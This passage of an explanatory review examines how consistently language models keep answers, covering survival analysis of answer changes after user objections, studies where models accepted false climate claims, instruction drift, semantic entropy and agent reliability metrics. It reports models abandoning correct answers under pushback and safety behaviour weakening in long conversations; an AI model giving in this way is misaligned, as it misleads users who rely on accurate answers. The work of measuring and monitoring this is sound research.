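Average accuracy after objections depends on both what a model knows and how firmly it keeps its answers, because questions it got wrong at the start count against it in every round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-highest accuracy after objections only because it started with the most correct answers, and it abandoned about a quarter of them.

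Some of the changes depended on the message the model received rather than the length of the conversation. Claude's accuracy was 62 percent in round 3, 49 percent in round 4 and 64 percent in round 5, and Qwen's also dipped in round 4. In a sample conversation from the paper, the fourth message is a flat disagreement. Li and colleagues describe shuffling the order of the messages, but thorough shuffling would have spread the effect of each message across all the rounds, so the published figures probably come mainly from one order. An evaluator who stopped at round 4 might have mistaken the effect of the disagreement for drift.

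When the program repeated the same message, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 69 and 73 percent in all eight rounds. Nearly all of its drop in accuracy came at the first objection. Gemini's accuracy fell from 67 percent in the first round to 27 percent in the second, then stayed near 30 percent. The researchers describe accuracy in this experiment as relatively stable, which fits GPT-4o much better than Gemini.

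GPT-4o's average score also depended on how its instructions described the user. It was 64 percent for a friendly user who might not understand everything and 71 percent for a sceptical user who might try to provoke errors.

Li and colleagues then tried to make GPT-4o less likely to change its answers by adding a confidence score, based on its token probabilities, to each earlier answer in the conversation history. Its average accuracy after objections rose from 71.3 to 74.8 percent and hardly declined between the first and last rounds. They didn't test whether the method also made GPT-4o harder to correct when its first answer was wrong.

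### The round at which an answer first changes

The problem with averaging the round in which the model first changes its answer is that it sometimes keeps the same answer through all eight rounds. Li and colleagues record these cases as 9, although the change might have come later or not at all.

Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed to study how long patients live, deals with this problem. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, their survival time is censored, meaning that the researchers know only its lower limit. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies survival analysis to conversations. It measures the time until the first wrong answer after an initially correct one, and a conversation without such an answer by round 8 is censored.

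If T is the round of the first wrong answer, the hazard h(t) is the probability of a change in round t, given that the answer has held until then:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the answer is still unchanged after round t:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose an evaluator has records of 100 conversations. In 40 of them, the user leaves after one round with the answer unchanged. The others can last up to three rounds.

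| Round | Conversations at risk | Answers that change | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The estimated chance that an answer survives three rounds is 48 percent. Counting the 40 short conversations as successes would raise the estimate to 64 percent, and leaving them out would lower it to 40 percent. The survival estimate uses each conversation for as long as it lasts, but it assumes that the users who left were as likely as the others to get a changed answer. This assumption fails if users leave because the model keeps giving the same answer.

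The hazard can fall even if the model doesn't become firmer. If half of its answers have a 50 percent chance of changing in each round and the other half never change, the hazard is 25 percent in the first round, 17 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. It falls because fragile answers make up a smaller share of those that haven't yet changed.

### Predicting a change

The survival study tested nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on the questions and objections from *Firm or Fickle?*, which produced 36,951 turns of data. Li and colleagues looked for features of a conversation that predict a change in a model's answer, particularly the embedding distance between one user message and the next.

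One study reports that a large jump between consecutive messages sharply increased the hazard, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. A larger total distance over all the messages so far seemed to lower it, and the study suggests that models adapt to a conversation that shifts gradually.

This explanation is open to doubt. The user's messages come from eight templates, so the distance between them depends heavily on which template follows which. The statistical models control for subject, difficulty, message length and language model, but not for the type of objection. A jump may therefore predict a change because it coincides with a more persuasive message.

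The total distance also grows with every round, so if a program adds it up only until the answer changes, conversations that keep the same answer longer will have larger totals for that reason alone. The paper is also inconsistent about total distance. It describes a high total as protective but defines the high-risk conversations as the quarter with the highest totals. Half of those had changed answers by about round 4, while the low-risk group typically kept the same answer almost to the end.

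The researchers compared two types of statistical model. In a Cox model, a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor in every round, while in an accelerated failure time model, it stretches or shrinks the time until the answer changes. The second type had a much lower prediction error, about 0.18 compared with 0.34. However, one version had an error of 0.000 in round 8, probably because the calculation left out the censored conversations by that point, so a model that always predicted a change could score perfectly.

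Li and colleagues also turned the survival estimates into a warning system. After each round, it calculates the chance that the answer will change in the next two:

risk = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

In a test on 140 conversations, the answer changed in 88. The system gave a warning before the change in 76 percent of those 88 and a false alarm in 19 percent of the other 52, so the answer changed in about 87 percent of the conversations with a warning. That share would be much lower in ordinary use, where fewer users apply this kind of pressure. If the answer changed in only 5 percent of conversations and both rates stayed the same, it would change in 17 percent of the conversations with a warning.

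### Pressure from users in two studies from 2026

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven models on repeated false statements and increasingly argumentative prompts. According to University of Arizona News, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which fits the idea that a model is more likely to keep an answer when many training texts support it.

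The researchers ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most persuadable model, mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that they couldn't interpret reliably, so the ranking may reflect the grading more than the model's position. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, corrected all their errors when they had a second chance. This is an improvement only if they also kept their correct answers, since a model that reversed every accept-or-reject judgement would also correct all its errors.

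Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers call reverberation. Survival analysis can't detect this because it stops at the first change, but an evaluator can by also counting the changes in each conversation. Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, argues that the weaknesses have persisted through three years of research, but the newest of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025.

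The other study is *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London (UCL) presented at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026. The full project covered up to 33 models in 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). In one experiment, the researchers asked 15 models neutral questions about climate science, then disagreed with the correct answers or presented plausible fabrications.

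IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that the models initially answered about 90 percent of the questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points after repeated challenges. The finding that all 15 eventually accepted some false claims doesn't tell us much about any one model, because a model with even a small chance of giving in on each question will probably do so at least once in a long test.

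News reports disagree about what the study's most widely quoted figure measures. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* says that models moved away from correct facts eight out of ten times when users mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK says that eight out of ten of the answers that changed did so at the first mild objection.

The second version fits the other results better. Accuracy fell from 90 percent to about 57 percent, so the models lost about 37 percent of their correct answers. If 80 percent of those answers had changed and stayed wrong, accuracy would have fallen to 18 percent. If eight-tenths of the losses came at the first objection, that objection changed about 29 percent of the correct answers, and later challenges changed only about 10 percent of the rest. As with GPT-4o in the repeated-message experiment, the first objection caused most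 of the losses.

The fabrications in this study test something different from plain disagreement, because the model may be unable to check a finding that a user invents and attributes to a real journal. The model is still wrong to accept the finding as settled, but it can reasonably say that the finding would matter if confirmed. Evaluators should therefore report results for invented evidence separately from those for displeasure, and count conditional replies separately from changed answers.

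### Instructions from the start of a conversation

Many chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that comes before the user's first message. The instructions might be to reply in French, keep to one subject or play a particular character. The developer expects the model to follow them for the whole conversation.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues measured how well chatbots keep following their system prompts as a conversation goes on. They gave two chatbots separate system prompts and let them talk to each other. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers suggest that a model's attention to the system prompt weakens as text accumulates after it. Both models are old, so current ones may drift at a different rate.

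An evaluator has to distinguish failures to follow earlier instructions from legitimate changes. If the system prompt sets French as the default and the user asks for English, the developer may want an English reply. A cleaner test sends a neutral question at turns 1, 10 and 50 and checks the language of the reply. The evaluator should repeat the test with several conversation histories, because a model is more likely to switch to English after a conversation partly in English than after an equally long one in French.

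### Personality questionnaires

A system prompt can also give a model a persona, a consistent character with its own traits and manner. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested how stable such traits are. They gave language models two standard psychological questionnaires, with 44 and 27 statements to rate from 1 to 5.

To vary the wording, the study used 100 paraphrases of each question, which Qwen3 235B wrote and two of the researchers checked and improved. To vary the conversation history, it included the earlier questions and answers in some runs but not others. The team also tried 250 random orders of the questions, several personas, and models with and without written reasoning. The main tests used temperature 0.

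Larger models gave more consistent ratings, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. A model that answered 4 in nine runs and 5 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3. An average standard deviation of this size can therefore come from occasional one-point changes, and doesn't by itself imply that the model's personality changes between runs.

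Tosato and colleagues report that changing the order of the questions can cause large shifts in a model's answers. Their software asks the questions one at a time, so order can affect the answers only through the conversation history. Without that history, each question's prompt would be the same in every order, and answers at temperature 0 would vary only through small arithmetic differences. The order effect is therefore evidence that a model's earlier answers about itself influence its later ones.

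Including the conversation history increased the variation for small models, even though their earlier answers could have helped them stay consistent. Some of this increase may come from the design. If the question order changes between runs, each run has a different history, and removing the history also removes that source of variation. Keeping the order fixed would show whether a history makes answers less stable even when it's always the same.

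Among the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the questions caused significantly more variation than reordering them. The 19 smaller models showed no significant difference. Compared with the ordinary assistant persona, a Buddhist monk persona made ratings less variable, and a persona based on a clinical description of schizophrenia made them more variable.

Written reasoning increased the variation between runs, even though the models usually became more confident in each rating. A model could make different arguments in separate runs and become confident in different answers. An evaluator therefore can't substitute a model's confidence in one run for repeated runs.

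The study measures how much answers vary between conversation histories, not whether they drift in one direction. To measure drift, an evaluator could give the same short questionnaire before a conversation, after 20 turns and after 50, using a separate copy of the conversation each time so that the questionnaire doesn't become part of the history. The answers would still be the model's descriptions of itself. Tosato and colleagues cite evidence that such descriptions correlate with behaviour, but a direct test would also measure what the model does, such as how often it flatters the user or refuses a request.

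Tosato and colleagues describe work at Anthropic on persona vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Researchers can use these vectors to monitor shifts in a persona during a conversation without asking the model about itself.

### Beliefs after long discussion or reading

A model's stated opinions can change even when nobody disputes a particular answer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng et al., 2025) compared models' views before and after long discussions or reading. It reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 percent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2 percent on political questions after it read texts from the opposing side.

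It is hard to judge whether a model is justified in changing its answer to a moral or political question, because these questions rarely have an agreed answer and a good argument is a reason to reconsider. A useful control is to give the model equally strong texts from both sides, in both orders. If it agrees with whichever text came last, the order is influencing its answer more than the arguments are.

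### What developers say about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some of its safeguards work more reliably in short conversations than in long ones, where parts of a model's safety training may degrade. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give a reply that violates its safeguards after many messages.

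OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described a new test for this problem. The company assembled long conversations based on realistic situations, selecting ones where the models were likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95 percent reliable in longer conversations.

A reliability rate of 96 percent in long conversations doesn't show how much reliability changes with length. The same model may also be 96 percent reliable in short conversations, or it may be 99.9 percent reliable in them, in which case its failure rate is forty times higher in long ones. Measuring the change requires sending the same sensitive message at the start of a new conversation and after a long history, with several runs of each.

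## When stable answers are wrong

An evaluator without an answer key can still check whether a model's answers to the same question contradict each other. If they do, at least one answer is wrong. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement does not prove that the answers are correct.

Disagreement also sets a minimum error rate, because at least one of any two contradictory answers is wrong. If two randomly chosen answers contradict each other with probability d, the average error rate is at least d/2. A model whose answers conflict 30 percent of the time is therefore wrong at least 15 percent of the time, but it could be wrong every time.

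Many researchers expect the stability of a model's answers to reveal something about its uncertainty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives the usual reasoning: a model that can reliably solve a problem should give consistent answers across different wordings, so variation may indicate uncertainty.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known measure based on this idea comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). It is designed to detect confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

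The method samples several answers to the same prompt and groups the ones that mean the same thing. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to the sotorasib question. Seven mean G12C, two mean G12D and one names another protein. The semantic entropy is

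−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

If all ten answers meant G12C, the entropy over meanings would be zero. Entropy that treated each wording as a separate answer would be 2.30 in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish uncertainty about the protein from variety in phrasing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher certainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old.

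The method can group answers incorrectly. When the researchers asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly reported a confabulation. Ten samples will also miss an answer with a probability of 5 percent about 60 percent of the time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) cites evidence that the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low.

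Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant to detect consistent mistakes, such as misconceptions learned from training data, and they don't claim that low entropy means an answer is correct.

### Defining hallucination as instability

In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) reserve the word "hallucination" for answers that change when someone rewords the prompt, and call a stable wrong answer bias or missing knowledge. The title is therefore true by definition, but the claim that making a model more stable also makes it more dependable needs evidence.

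Their argument relies on the statistical division of error into bias and variance. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its error rate divides exactly into

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

where the first part is squared bias and the second is variance. When p is 0.9, variance accounts for 0.09 of the error rate of 0.10. When p is 0.2, it accounts for only 0.16 of 0.80. Making the model always give its most common answer would remove all the error in the first case. In the second, if the most common answer is wrong, it would make the model wrong every time.

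Flouro and Chadwick tried to reduce the variance by compressing Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Their method removes parameters in stages and trains what remains to imitate a larger model. They measured stability as the average mode share over paraphrases, with no random sampling. Stability rose from 23.8 to 55.9 percent after they removed 32 percent of the parameters.

A second set of results doesn't support this gain. On 50 maths problems with ten paraphrases each, stability rose only from 29.6 to 31.6 percent. On 50 factual questions, it fell from 44.0 to 23.2 percent. The paper doesn't identify the prompts behind the larger gain. It attributes the factual result to compression making the model settle on wrong answers, but a lower mode share means the answers became more scattered.

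One of its examples does show a model becoming more stable and wrong. When asked for the largest planet, the original model gave answers such as Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, while the compressed model replied "the largest planet is the sun" to six of the ten paraphrases. Flouro and Chadwick conclude that stability must always be reported alongside accuracy, yet they report no accuracy for either model. They also developed the compression method, for which a patent is pending, so independent tests would be especially useful.

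### The same wrong answer every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) measures how often models repeat a wrong answer. It compares each model's answer at temperature 0 with 15 more at temperature 0.5, and calls an error self-consistent if the first answer is wrong and all 16 have the same meaning. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

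The team then tested several ways of detecting errors. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
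| Same, with a second model's internal activity | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of zero. The other methods' lower scores are more informative, because they suggest that these errors also look more like correct answers in the model's probabilities and internal activity.

Semantic entropy can have a good overall AUROC despite this weakness. If a quarter of Llama's errors were self-consistent, it would score 0.78, and if three-quarters were, it would score 0.57. The measure should therefore become less useful as models improve and make fewer inconsistent errors, although Farquhar and colleagues found no such decline among models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

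Self-consistent errors can make up a large share of a model's errors. In the marketing study that tested each of 719 hypotheses ten times, the hypotheses that GPT-5 mini always got wrong accounted for about 70 percent of its errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports a lower share in a small audit, where three further samples all supported the original answer in four of nine DeepSeek errors and two of eight Sonnet errors. Agreement still helped somewhat to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790.

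Training can make answers more uniform without making them correct. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question. For Qwen3-14B, all ten had the same meaning on 1.0 percent of questions before the model was trained to act as an assistant and on 28.5 percent afterwards. The effect was much smaller in some other model families, and the percentages depend heavily on how a program groups the answers by meaning.

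Some answers that stay the same across repeated samples change when the answer options are reordered. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports graduate-level science questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every sample of every run. But when the researchers shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority choice had the same content as before on only 35 percent of them. Part of its apparent certainty came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

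A second model can expose other errors. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But the two models share some misconceptions, and comparing their answers would not reveal those.

### Stable replies during a collapse in accuracy

A model can also become consistently wrong during a conversation. In his 100-turn record-keeping test, Şenol measured accuracy and several signals that a monitoring program could calculate without knowing the right answer. The signals based on repeated replies are complete only for GPT-4o-mini, which gave three replies to each prompt.

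| Measure, GPT-4o-mini with full history | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Similarity between repeated replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Agreement between final answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Absence of contradictions within a reply | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Şenol attributes stable wrong answers to the model becoming anchored on a wrong state. Suppose warehouse B holds 42 crates, but the model has reported 52. The user then says that ten more have arrived. If the model generates three new replies, it may each time take the 52 from the conversation history, add ten and answer 62. The addition is correct, the replies agree and none of them contradicts itself, but the right answer is 52. Because all three replies start from the same history, comparing them measures the model's uncertainty given that history but doesn't show whether the history is right.

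The experiment didn't isolate this mechanism, but the study that planted errors in models' earlier replies gives it some support. The similarity score compares the text of whole replies, so two that differ only in their final number can still score very high. Agreement between the final answers fell, so GPT-4o-mini wasn't just repeating the same wrong numbers. Its replies may have settled into a fixed format while the numbers in them still varied.

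The fall in agreement greatly understated the rise in errors. By the d/2 rule, the disagreement between final answers implied an error rate of at least 10 percent at the start and 18 percent at the end, but the actual rate rose from 39 to 92 percent. Between turns 6 and 15, agreement rose slightly while accuracy halved.

### A preprint that claims instability predicts failure

Pendyala's engrXiv preprint, *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, reports a seemingly opposite result from public conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its instability score predicted whether a failure would occur within the next three turns with an AUROC of 0.806. In the main test, failures followed 89 percent of turns in the highest-risk state and 38 percent of those in the lowest.

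The two studies use "instability" to mean different things. In Pendyala's, a classifier reads each prompt and reply and estimates how many of seven criteria, such as relevance, justification and completeness, the reply fails. The instability score rises when recent replies look worse than earlier ones or when several poor replies come in a row. Because the score doesn't compare repeated answers to the same prompt, it could predict some failures even if agreement between those answers predicted none.

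| | Şenol | Pendyala |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 30 per model, 100 turns each | 553 in the main set, about six turns on average |
| Judge of correctness | Program that calculates the exact answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human spot checks |
| Control for difficulty | Calibrated question levels | None, but compares turns within a conversation |
| False alarms | Thresholds set for a 5 percent target | No alarm threshold or false-alarm rate |

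In the spot checks, human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of Gemini's labels. However, Gemini counts incomplete answers and weak reasoning as failures, and these overlap with the seven criteria. Part of the prediction may therefore come from two judges agreeing about style and completeness.

Failures were also common, occurring in 46 percent of turns in the main set. If turns were independent, 84 percent of three-turn stretches would contain at least one, so even an alarm raised at random would usually be followed by a failure within three turns. Without a false-alarm rate, a developer can't tell how often the system would interrupt a conversation that was going well.

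Pendyala rules out some simple explanations. The score no longer predicted failure when the labels were shuffled. Instability was also higher in the five turns before a failure than in the five turns before those, so the score does more than separate bad conversations from good ones. But at this failure rate, the five turns before a failure would usually contain other failures, so the score may be detecting trouble that has already started. A useful baseline would predict that one failed turn will be followed by another.

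The claim that high-risk states persist is weaker, because the score averages over the last few turns. Neighbouring scores share much of their data, so they would tend to be similar even if the quality of each reply were independent. For the significant differences in the held-out data, failure was about 1.2 to 1.7 times as likely after the highest-risk state as after the lowest, compared with up to 2.76 times in the main set.

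Both papers are preprints, so publication status isn't a reason to prefer either. Şenol's evidence for his claim is stronger because he used exact answers, fixed his main analyses before calculating the outcomes and published the code. Pendyala's result is a reason to test whether quality scores work as warnings, but it doesn't show that stable replies are correct.

### How large a drop one conversation can reveal

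Even accuracy itself is hard to monitor within one conversation, because a program has only a few answers to average. Şenol derives the smallest drop that a simple alarm can detect. Suppose accuracy is p₀ before a change and p₁ after it, and the program averages the last W turns of m conversations. The drop δ = p₀ − p₁ must satisfy

δ ≥ [z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / √(mW)

where α is the chance of a false alarm, β is the chance of detecting a real drop, and the z values come from the normal distribution. For 5 percent false alarms and 80 percent detection, they are 1.645 and 0.842.

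With an accuracy of 0.8 and a window of 20 turns, the program expects 16 correct answers and raises an alarm at about 13. A fall from 0.80 to 0.56 is the smallest it can detect, since

(1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.496) / √20 = 0.24

Pooling conversations shrinks this figure roughly with the square root of their number.

| Conversations pooled | Smallest drop, one check | Smallest drop, 67 checks |
|---|---|---|
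| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The last column applies when the program checks after every turn from 34 to 100 and divides the 5 percent false-alarm allowance among the checks. The formula also assumes errors are independent. If they cluster, the detectable drop is larger. In simulations, the alarms Şenol used detected a drop in a single conversation within 33 turns 80 percent of the time only when accuracy fell by about 0.5.

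This limit helps explain why the alarms missed Şenol's scheduled changes in difficulty, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3. They missed the much larger collapse under the full history for a different reason. Accuracy began to fall at the first turn, so the program had no normal period to compare later turns with.

Pooling can reveal a problem that occurs in many conversations at about the same turn, but it can't identify which conversations have gone wrong. The developer also needs many normal conversations to verify the false-alarm rate. If 12 of them produce no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below 5 percent would take 59 conversations without an alarm.

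### Resetting the conversation when token entropy rises

*ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) uses a different signal, the entropy of the model's token probabilities, calculated at every token and averaged over the reply. If this average rises by more than a set threshold from one turn to the next, the system asks the model to rewrite all the user's messages as a single prompt. A new copy of the model answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from there without the earlier replies.

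The researchers tested this on five of the tasks that Laban and colleagues had split across several turns. GPT-4o averaged 75.6 with resets, 51.4 in the ordinary conversation and 79.2 with a single message. The resets can't easily account for the 24-point gain over the ordinary conversation. GPT-4o triggered about one reset per 51 messages, or roughly one for every eight or nine questions, so the average would rise by only about 12 points even if every reset turned a complete failure into a perfect answer.

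Khalid and colleagues took the no-reset scores from the earlier study instead of rerunning those conversations, so other differences between the experiments may explain much of the remaining gain. Their comparison of reset methods is more direct. With Llama 3.1 8B, resets triggered by entropy raised accuracy more than random or regularly spaced resets on three tasks. On one of them, the entropy method also used fewer resets than either alternative.

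ERGO hasn't been tested in Şenol's setting, because he didn't collect token probabilities. It might fail to trigger if the model continues confidently from a wrong total, or if the model's uncertainty rises too slowly to produce a spike. A reset would remove the model's wrong replies, but the model would still have to work through every delivery and correction the user had reported. But token entropy can vary even when repeated answers agree. Liu found that token entropy distinguished right from wrong answers slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6, on the TruthfulQA questions where all ten samples fell into one group.

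### Asking again in a fresh context

To find an error that comes from the conversation history, a program can ask the same question in a new context and compare the answers. The new context might contain only the user's messages, or the current question and a verified record of the facts. If the answer is 62 crates in the conversation and 52 in the new context, at least one is wrong.

Asking again in the same conversation is much less useful. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that repeating a question corrected almost none of the wrong answers, and that an unsupported objection made answers unstable but no more accurate.

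Şenol recommends comparing a model's answer with the one it gives when asked again in a new conversation, but he hasn't tested whether this would warn users of errors. His shorter study, in which models solved maths problems with and without their own earlier replies, allows a rough estimate of how often it would. Comparing the two answers would have revealed a difference whenever one was right and the other wrong.

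| Model | Wrong with its own replies | Of these, right in the fresh version | Right with its own replies | Of these, wrong in the fresh version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 12 | 33 | 2 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 7 | 6 | 41 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 45 | 16 | 3 | 2 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the comparison would have flagged at least 12 of 15 errors and only two of 33 correct answers. It would have been less dependable for Mistral-7B, which usually failed in both versions. A fresh context also can't correct a misconception the model has in every conversation.

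Over 100 turns, re-querying the model with the verified record would work better than re-querying it with only the user's messages. After turn 20, GPT-4o-mini was 56 percentage points more accurate with the record than with the full history, so the two answers would have differed on at least 56 percent of those turns. But a developer who has such a record can give it to the model at every turn, instead of using it only to check answers from a failing conversation.

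## Combining the measures into a record over time

To find out whether language models are becoming more dependable, an evaluator has to take the same measurements on every new release. These need to cover several aspects of reliability, because a new version can give more consistent answers across runs and still lose accuracy faster in long conversations. Rabanser and colleagues have made the most complete attempt at such a set of measurements, though for agents rather than chatbots.

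### Twelve metrics in four groups

Their metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, simulated customers ask an airline's agent to change bookings or issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

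Each agent attempted every task five times in its original wording, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on the team's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages scores across the two benchmarks.

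| Metric | What it measures | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Same result across five runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| Action types | Same mix of actions across runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Action order | Same sequence of actions across runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resource consistency | Similar cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Calibration | Match between confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
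| Discrimination | Higher confidence in successes than in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier score | 1 minus the squared error of stated confidence | 0.43–0.84 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy kept on paraphrases | 0.76–0.96 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
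| Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Safety is excluded from the average because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1 percent would still get a high score.

### Two years of releases

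Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall reliability of 0.79 and a consistency of 0.61 on what appears to be GAIA, compared with 0.89 and 0.84 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier than the open web does, but they haven't tested this.

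Progress also differed by metric. Calibration and compliance improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or declined on GAIA, so newer models estimate their overall success rate better but are no better at predicting which GAIA tasks they will fail. Most agents were already near the maximum for fault and environment robustness. Outcome consistency stayed low, and prompt robustness varied widely between models.

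The researchers also found that agents repeat the same types of action more consistently than the same order, with dashboard averages of about 0.84 for types and 0.70 for order. Under the published formulas, the order score can never exceed the type score, so only the size of the gap is informative. For example, if one run searches, reads and writes while another reads, searches and writes, the runs match perfectly on types but score only 0.33 on order.

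How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. The lowest-ranked agent on the dashboard has an accuracy of 16.7 percent and a reliability of 0.69, and the highest-ranked has 74.6 percent and 0.87. Accuracy differs by 58 points and reliability by only 18, but reliability starts much nearer its maximum. As a share of the distance from the lowest-ranked agent's score to a perfect score, the differences are 70 percent for accuracy and 58 percent for reliability, which is a much smaller lag.

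Nor is the overall score independent of accuracy, as the researchers intended. We can calculate the correlations from the dashboard.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy across 15 agents |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.93 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.12 |

Most of the connection comes from the Brier score. An agent that always reports 90 percent confidence would get 0.35 if it succeeded on 20 percent of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80 percent, although it is equally unable to judge its own work in both cases. Outcome consistency and prompt robustness correlate much more weakly with accuracy, and neither correlation is statistically significant with 15 agents. The evidence that reliability differs from capability is therefore stronger for these two metrics than for the overall score.

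### Outcome consistency with five runs

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the observed success rate on each task, so consistent failure scores as high as consistent success. The agent with 16.7 percent accuracy scores 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15 results, while one with 50.3 percent accuracy has the lowest, 0.55.

The formula also overstates consistency when there are few runs. If p is the true success rate and K is the number of runs, the expected score is

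E[(2p̂ − 1)²] = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) / K

An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a true consistency of 0, but it scores 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.1 with ten. Results from studies with different numbers of runs therefore aren't comparable.

Princeton chose this version deliberately after correcting an error in the preprint, whose formula gave zero to every task with any mixture of successes and failures. The researchers wanted to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate what would happen in others. A record that spans many releases needs the estimate. If C is the average observed score, an unbiased version is

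(KC − 1) / (K − 1)

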